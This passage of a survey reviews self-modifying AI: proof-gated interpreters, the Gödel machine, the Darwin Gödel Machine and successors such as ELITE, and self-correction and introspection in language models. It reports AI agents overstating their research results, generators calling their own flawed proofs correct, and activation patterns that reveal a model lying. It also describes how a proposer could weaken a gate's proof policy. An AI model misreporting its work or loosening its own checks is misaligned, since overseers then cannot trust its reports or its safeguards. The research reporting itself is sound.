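2. The proposer attaches a Lean proof that the new interpreter is a conservative extension of the old one. Roughly, this means that any program which already gave a result still gives an equivalent one.
3. The gate between levels 0 and 1 has Lean's kernel check the proof, and then replaces base-apply.
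4. Now (2 3 4) returns 24, and (+ 1 2) still returns 3.

A second proposal would double every numerical result. It would change the value of (+ 1 2) from 3 to 6, so it is not a conservative extension, and no valid proof can show that it is one. The gate rejects it before it takes effect.

This policy protects existing behaviour whether or not it is right. If the original interpreter added two numbers wrongly, the gate would reject the correction, because the correction would change a result. Someone would have to change the gate's policy first.

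Amin's system allows this. The policy for the gate between levels 0 and 1 is stored at the level above, and a program can change it only through the gate between levels 1 and 2. That gate's policy can also be changed, but only through a third gate, and so on. The lower gates therefore depend on the policies higher up. If the second gate accepted any change to the first gate's policy, a proposer could remove the proof requirement and then install the doubling rule.

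Suppose instead that the second gate requires a proof that any new version of the first gate accepts only conservative extensions. If the new version relies on Lean proofs, the proposer must show that whatever Lean proves about conservative extensions is true. This is the Löbian obstacle again, and overcoming it requires a stronger theory at the second gate. A more modest policy would require a proof that the new version accepts nothing the old one would have rejected. The proposer could prove this by comparing the two programs, without assuming that Lean is sound, but the first gate could then only become stricter.

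In a real machine, the tower needs a highest gate whose policy nothing inside the system can change, and people have to choose that policy. They also have to trust that the formal definition of a conservative extension matches what they want, and that Lean's kernel works. If every gate uses the same kernel, a bug like the one in July could open all of them, however many levels there are. Using a different checker at each gate would reduce this risk. Amin leaves open which systems and gates are incompatible in principle.

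## What current AI systems gain from inspecting and changing themselves

A gate like Amin's accepts a change to a program only with a proof that the change is acceptable. In 2003 Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed an agent that would require such a proof before changing any part of its program, including the part that searches for proofs. The design remains impractical, and the self-modifying agents that researchers have built rely on tests or on reading their own code. Language models also inspect themselves in simpler ways, by checking their own answers and reporting on their internal states.

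### The Gödel machine

Schmidhuber (2009), in *Ultimate Cognition à la Gödel*, describes an agent that he calls a Gödel machine. It starts with two programs. One deals with the environment and can be any ordinary learning method. The other searches for proofs in a theory A, whose axioms describe the hardware, the initial software, the environment and the machine's utility function, which is typically the total reward it can expect over the rest of its life. The software can contain a description of itself for the same reason that a quine can print itself. The machine then works as follows:

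1. The proof searcher produces a candidate program, called switchprog, which may rewrite any part of the software, including the proof searcher.
2. It looks for a proof in A that running switchprog now has a higher expected utility than continuing to search.
3. If it finds one, the machine runs switchprog.

The comparison in step 2 takes all later candidates into account, because continuing to search might lead to a better rewrite. Schmidhuber therefore calls each rewrite "globally optimal", meaning that making it is worth more than waiting for another one, though the new program need not be the best possible.

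His theorem assumes that A is consistent, but a consistent theory can prove false statements, as PA + ¬Con(PA) does. If A proved a false comparison of utilities, the machine could carry out a harmful rewrite. The theorem needs the stronger assumption that A proves only true comparisons of utilities.

The machine can also inspect itself while it runs. One instruction turns the contents of part of its memory into a theorem, such as "bits 6 to 9 were 1001 at time 7,775,555". The instruction first checks whether reading these contents would change them and, if so, does nothing. As in 3-Lisp, the result describes the machine's state a moment earlier.

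Incompleteness limits what the machine can gain from inspecting and rewriting itself. Even with unlimited computing time, it must ignore every improvement whose value A cannot prove, and for some environments and utility functions it can never prove that any rewrite is useful. A rewrite that keeps a proof searcher can also face the Löbian obstacle, because its value depends on what later proofs in A will justify. Programmers often improve software without proving anything, by trying a change and measuring the result. This counts against Schmidhuber's view that these limits should not worry us because humans cannot do much without a proof either.

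The time it takes to find proofs is a more immediate problem. The initial searcher tries proof-finding programs and gives longer ones a smaller share of the time. If there are ten possible instructions, a program of 50 instructions gets one part in 10⁵⁰. The machine could in principle prove that a faster searcher is better and switch to it, but it has to find that proof with the slow initial one.

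### The Darwin Gödel Machine

*Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that tests its changes to itself instead of requiring a proof that they will help. Each coding agent in the system combines a language model with a Python program that gives the model instructions and tools. The agents edit only this program, and the model stays fixed. The effect of a new tool depends on how the model was trained, and nobody can prove it in advance.

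The system starts with one agent and repeats these steps 80 times:

1. Choose a parent from an archive of agents, favouring those with high scores and few offspring.
2. The parent reads the logs of its own attempts at programming tasks and proposes a new feature.
3. It writes this feature into its code, which produces a new agent.
4. The new agent attempts the tasks. It joins the archive if it can still edit code, even if it scores lower than its parent.

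On SWE-bench, a set of real problems from Python projects, the score rose from 20.0% to 50.0%. On Polyglot, which covers several programming languages, it rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. The changes included tools for viewing a few lines of a file and replacing an exact piece of text, whereas the first agent could only view or replace whole files. Later agents also made several attempts at a task and had a model choose the best. The SWE-bench search used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but the improvements carried over to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with which the first agent solved 19.0% of the tasks and the best one 59.5%.

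None of the systems in this section depends on a Gödel-style sentence. A coding agent does not need the recursion theorem either, because it reads its own files from disk as it would read any other program's. The Gödel machine needs a formal description of its own program, but its proofs compare utilities and do not require a sentence that refers to its own provability.

### Holding the editor fixed

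To test whether self-application helps, Zhang and colleagues also ran a version in which the first agent made every change, however good the agents in the archive became. This version reached 39.0% on SWE-bench, so 19 of the 30 points gained by the full system did not require an improving editor. On the Polyglot tasks used during the search, it reached 28.0% and the full system reached 38.0%, a difference of only five tasks out of 50. Three runs of the full system on Polyglot averaged 40.7% with a standard deviation of 2.3 points. This makes luck a less likely explanation for the difference, but the runs do not show how much the fixed-editor version varies.

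The fixed editor also broke more of the agents it changed. Only 32.5% of its agents could still edit code, compared with 51.3% in the full system. But removing the archive, so that each agent could only build on the latest version, lowered the scores more than keeping the editor fixed did, to 23.0% and 14.0%.

In the Darwin Gödel Machine, people wrote the procedure that turns an agent's failures into a proposed change to its code, and the agents cannot edit that procedure. *Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) made it part of the code that agents can edit. On Polyglot, scores rose from 8.4% to 26.7%, which was no better than the Darwin Gödel Machine's result. The advantage appeared in other fields, on tasks such as predicting whether a conference had accepted a research paper and designing reward functions for training a simulated robot.

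On the paper task, the score rose from 0.0 to 0.710, while agents changed by a fixed editor stayed at a median of 0.0. Much of that gain came from learning how to submit an answer. The first agent scored zero because its answers were in the wrong format, and a coin toss would get about half of these decisions right. Better evidence comes from the robot task, where the score rose from 0.060 to 0.372, compared with 0.213 for agents changed by the fixed editor.

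When people adapted the Darwin Gödel Machine to each task by hand, it scored 0.590 on papers and 0.348 on robots. These scores are not statistically significantly different from those of the hyperagents. An editable procedure seems to save people the work of adapting the system, but it doesn't clearly do that work better than they do.

A further experiment separates the effect of an editor's skill from the effect of working on itself. The researchers took editors that had developed on papers and robots, stopped them from changing, and had them improve agents that grade solutions to olympiad mathematics problems. The original editor made no progress in 50 rounds. The experienced editors improved the score by 0.630 when working on the agents they had developed with, and by 0.620 when working on the plain first agent. An editor's skill therefore mattered, and it carried over to an agent with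 a different history.

These scores also started at zero because of the answer format. Experience mostly helped editors improve faster. After 200 rounds of changes, experienced editors reached 0.640 and new ones 0.610, a difference that was not significant. The experienced editors had written tools for tracking scores and keeping notes. In one note, an editor recorded that agents had accepted 94% of papers after a recent change and that accuracy had dropped from 61% to 52%, and described the change as an over-correction.

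*SelfSearch* (Yang, Kong and Jo, 2026) repeated the fixed-editor comparison with newer models. During the search, each agent reads records of earlier attempts at self-modification, including the reasoning, actions and resulting code, and then edits a copy of itself. The agents see no benchmark tasks during this process. The table gives the fixed-editor comparisons from all three projects. The *SelfSearch* scores are averages over two agents after ten generations.

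| System and test | First agent | Fixed editor | Improving editor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Darwin Gödel Machine, SWE-bench | 20.0% | 39.0% | 50.0% |
| Darwin Gödel Machine, Polyglot | 14.0% | 28.0% | 38.0% |
| Hyperagents, robot rewards | 0.060 | 0.213 | 0.372 |
| SelfSearch with GPT-5.6, SWE-bench | 75.0% | 74.6% | 76.2% |
| SelfSearch with DeepSeek-V4, SWE-bench | 81.7% | 83.8% | 86.7% |

SelfSearch used 120 tasks, so its last two columns differ by only two to four tasks per agent, too few to establish a benefit. A strong model may already edit code well with simple tools, leaving less for an improved editor to add. The search as a whole sometimes helped more. On Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks, one GPT agent improved from 43.8% to 55.1%, although the other reached only 44.9%.

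Even if the improving editor had a clear advantage, this would show only that better editors make better changes. A separate agent with the same tools could do the editing, so the result would not show that an editor has to work on itself. Self-modification is still convenient when the task is programming, because the same improvement helps with both the task and the next edit.

### Choosing changes without testing them

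Most successors of the Darwin Gödel Machine still test their agents but differ in how they use the results. The survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which judges an agent by its whole line of descendants. *Mendel Gödel Machine* (2026) describes a system that bases each change on evidence from several tasks and lines of descent, whereas earlier systems typically used one agent's failure on one task. *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (2026) presents AIDE², which measures how well agents do AI research instead of using programming scores as a proxy.

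Ren, Rong and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation-Free Recursive Self-Improvement for Coding Agents*, asked whether agents could choose their changes without such tests. Schmidhuber is one of the co-authors. In each generation of their system, ELITE, the agent does the following:

1. It reads its own source code and proposes seven improvements.
2. It implements each one in a separate copy of itself.
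3. Fixed checks remove any copy that does not compile or lacks a required function.
4. The agent reads the remaining copies, decides which changes fit together, and writes those into a single new version.
5. Stricter checks run a few basic operations. If the new version fails, the old one stays.

For example, one copy could read a command's complete output, another reported whether the command had succeeded, and the new version did both.

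ELITE improved from 60.0% to 85.6% on 60 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a harder benchmark related to SWE-bench. The Darwin and Huxley-Gödel Machines reached 86.7% and 88.3%, but they had used the same 60 tasks to choose their agents. On SWE-bench Verified, which none of the systems had used, ELITE scored 73.3%, the other two scored 63.3% and 65.3%, and the initial agent scored 64.0%. ELITE took about 5 hours, while the others took 43 and 16.

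This is good evidence that reading code can replace much of the testing, at least for programs of this size. Without the fixed checks, however, the final agents scored lower than the first agent on all three benchmarks, and their average fell from 62.7% to 52.0%. Choosing agents by testing them can also give better results on the tested tasks. When Ren and colleagues tested the seven copies in each generation and kept the best, the final agent reached 91.7% on SWE-bench Pro. It scored lower than ELITE on the other benchmarks, though this comparison rests on a single run.

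A programmer or another model could read the same files as ELITE and combine the same changes, so ELITE has no information about itself that an outsider could not get. Its advantage is that it can inspect and change itself quickly and repeatedly, without waiting for anyone else.

### Language models that check their own answers

A language model can also write an answer, look for mistakes in it, and answer again. Jie Huang and colleagues tested this on school mathematics problems in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (2023). GPT-4's accuracy fell from 95.5% to 91.5% after one round of review and to 89.0% after two. GPT-3.5's accuracy fell from 75.9% to 74.7%. Some earlier studies had reported gains because they used the known correct answers to decide when to stop the review. GPT-3.5 reached 84.3% with this method.

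The models in those experiments were told to review their work but not trained to do it. Aviral Kumar and colleagues at Google DeepMind trained a model for this in *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning* (2024). The training rewarded correct second attempts and gave extra credit for turning a wrong answer into a right one. Before training, a second attempt lowered the model's accuracy on competition mathematics by 11.2 percentage points. Afterwards, it raised accuracy from 60.0% to 64.4%. The rewards depended on known correct answers, but the trained model could review new work without them.

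Written proofs are harder to grade automatically, because a correct final result does not make the argument correct. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (2025), from the Chinese company DeepSeek, describes training in three stages:

1. Train a verifier to find faults in proofs and grade them, using grades from human experts.
2. Train a second verifier to check that the faults reported by the first are real.
3. Train a generator to write a proof and then assess it. About three quarters of its reward depends on the quality of the proof, and the rest on the accuracy of its own assessment.

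DeepSeek had found that a generator tends to label its own proofs correct even when a separate verifier easily finds faults in them. The third stage rewards the generator for reporting such faults. Given a large amount of computing time to generate and check proofs, the trained model scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam competition, where the best human score was 90.

So self-checking can work very well, but here the model learned it from outside judges. Self-checking also does not require special self-knowledge, because the generator applies a general skill at judging proofs to its own proof, and another copy of the model could check the same text.

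To improve its output, a system must correct errors as well as find them. Jaiswal (2026), in *Towards Smarter and Safer Self-Improving AI*, studied image generators that revise their pictures in response to a separate critic. Sometimes the critic overlooked a missing feature, so the generator never added it. In other cases the critic was right, but the editing model could not make the change.

Research is a harder test of self-assessment than a mathematics competition, because a reader can check a proof from the page but may need to rerun experiments to judge a research report. In October 2026 the research group Epoch AI published *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, in which AI agents tried to invent a training method as good as a recent human one they had not seen. After thousands of dollars' worth of experiments, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved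 2%. The agents' write-ups overstated these results. Jaiswal notes that an agent may know more than its evaluator about what it did and found. That makes the agent's honesty important and independent measurement more useful than another round of self-review.

### Language models that report on their own states

People usually assume that they know some things about themselves more directly than others do. To test whether this is true of a language model, researchers compare its reports about itself with what another model or a person can work out. Accurate reports alone are not enough evidence, because a model could base them on training text about language models or on its own earlier words, and an outside observer could do the same.

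In *Looking Inward* (2024), Felix Binder and colleagues tested whether a model can predict its own behaviour better than another model can. They trained a model to predict simple properties of its own answers to hypothetical questions, such as the second letter of its reply. They then trained a different model on records of the first model's behaviour to make the same predictions. Llama 70B predicted its own behaviour correctly 48.5% of the time, while GPT-4o, a stronger model, predicted Llama's behaviour correctly 31.8% of the time. The advantage did not extend to more complex tasks.

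This suggests that Llama used something beyond the records. But an observer who can run Llama could ask it the original question, which would usually be more accurate than either prediction. The result therefore shows an advantage over an observer who sees only examples of behaviour.

In October 2025 Anthropic published *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, by Jack Lindsey. It tests whether models notice a change to their activations, the numbers that a model computes while processing text. The main experiment had three steps:

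1. Record the activations when the model processes a word such as "bread", and subtract the average for other words. The difference represents the concept.
2. Add this difference to the activations during an unrelated conversation.
3. Ask the model whether it notices an injected thought and, if so, what the thought is about.

Claude Opus 4.1 detected and named the injected concept about 20% of the time at the best injection strength and location. It almost never reported an injected thought when there was none. In successful trials, it reported the injection before it had written anything about the concept, so it could not have inferred the injection from its own words.

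In another experiment, Lindsey inserted an out-of-place word into the model's reply and asked whether the model had meant to write it. The model usually said the word was an accident. When Lindsey also added the matching concept to the model's earlier activations, it more often said it had meant to write the word, and sometimes made up a reason. The model's answers therefore depended on its internal state, but tampering with that state could make them wrong.

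In *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (2025), Siyuan Song, Jennifer Hu and Kyle Mahowald asked 21 models directly about grammar and word prediction, and compared the answers with the probabilities the models assign to sentences. A model usually gives a grammatical sentence a higher probability than a similar ungrammatical one. The models' answers were often correct, but a model's answers matched its own probabilities no better than they matched those of a similar model.

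The two results are compatible. Song and colleagues tested ordinary knowledge of language, which similar models largely share, whereas Lindsey tested whether a model could detect an artificial disturbance in a single conversation. A model could do this without having special access to its knowledge of language.

In *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* (2025), Song and colleagues proposed a stricter standard, under which a model introspects only if it gets information about its internal states more reliably than an outsider could with the same or less computation. They showed that models can seem introspective when they discuss their temperature, a setting that controls how random their output is, and still fail this standard.

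Ely Hahami and colleagues tried to reproduce Lindsey's main result with a much smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B, in *Feeling the Strength but Not the Source* (2025). Llama also named the injected concept 20% of the time. Its performance collapsed when they changed the wording or offered a list of concepts to choose from, but it could classify the strength of an injection into four levels with up to 70% accuracy, compared with 25% by chance. The model seems to detect a change more reliably than it can identify the concept injected.

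Someone who reads only the conversation cannot tell that Lindsey has altered the model's activations, so a model that detects the change has information the reader lacks. But measuring the activations may reveal more than the model reports. Jaiswal found a pattern in a model's activations that indicates, word by word, whether it is lying. Strengthening the opposite pattern raised the share of truthful answers from about 20% to about 60%, even though the model had instructions to lie. Such measurements have an obvious advantage over asking the model when it might mislead its users.

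### Whether self-improvement requires self-assessment

Liu and van der Schaar (2025) argue in *Position* that agents must assess themselves to keep improving across many kinds of task. They mean that an agent should know its abilities, decide what to learn and how, and revise those decisions based on its progress. In most current systems, people design this process in advance. Liu and van der Schaar expect a fixed process to fail when the tasks change or the agent outgrows it. For example, if an agent becomes better at solving problems than at judging its solutions, a process that relies on its judgement stops helping.

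One of their examples is Voyager, an agent that plays Minecraft. It keeps track of its skills and chooses its next goals based on them, and it did better than a version that followed a curriculum written by an expert. The original Darwin Gödel Machine also supports their argument. Its procedure for proposing changes was designed for programming, and the machine made almost no progress on papers or robots until people rewrote that procedure.

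But agents can improve a great deal without such self-assessment. Programs that learned Go and chess by playing against themselves surpassed every human player using a fixed learning algorithm that people designed. Liu and van der Schaar also discuss STaR, a method that trains a model on its own explanations when they led to correct answers. The model learns to solve harder problems without assessing its abilities or monitoring its progress. Liu and van der Schaar could reply that these successes are narrow and that each new field may need a new design. The examples therefore refute only the claim that all self-improvement needs self-assessment.

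The hyperagents come closest to what Liu and van der Schaar want, and they transfer useful methods between fields. But their notes about what to change next include scores from tests that people chose, and in the main experiments people also fixed the rule for selecting parents. ELITE and SelfSearch work without test scores, but only over short periods. In one ten-generation run of ELITE, the first accepted change raised the score from 60.0% to 81.7%. The other four accepted changes added only five points in total, and the score fell twice, which the agent could not detect.
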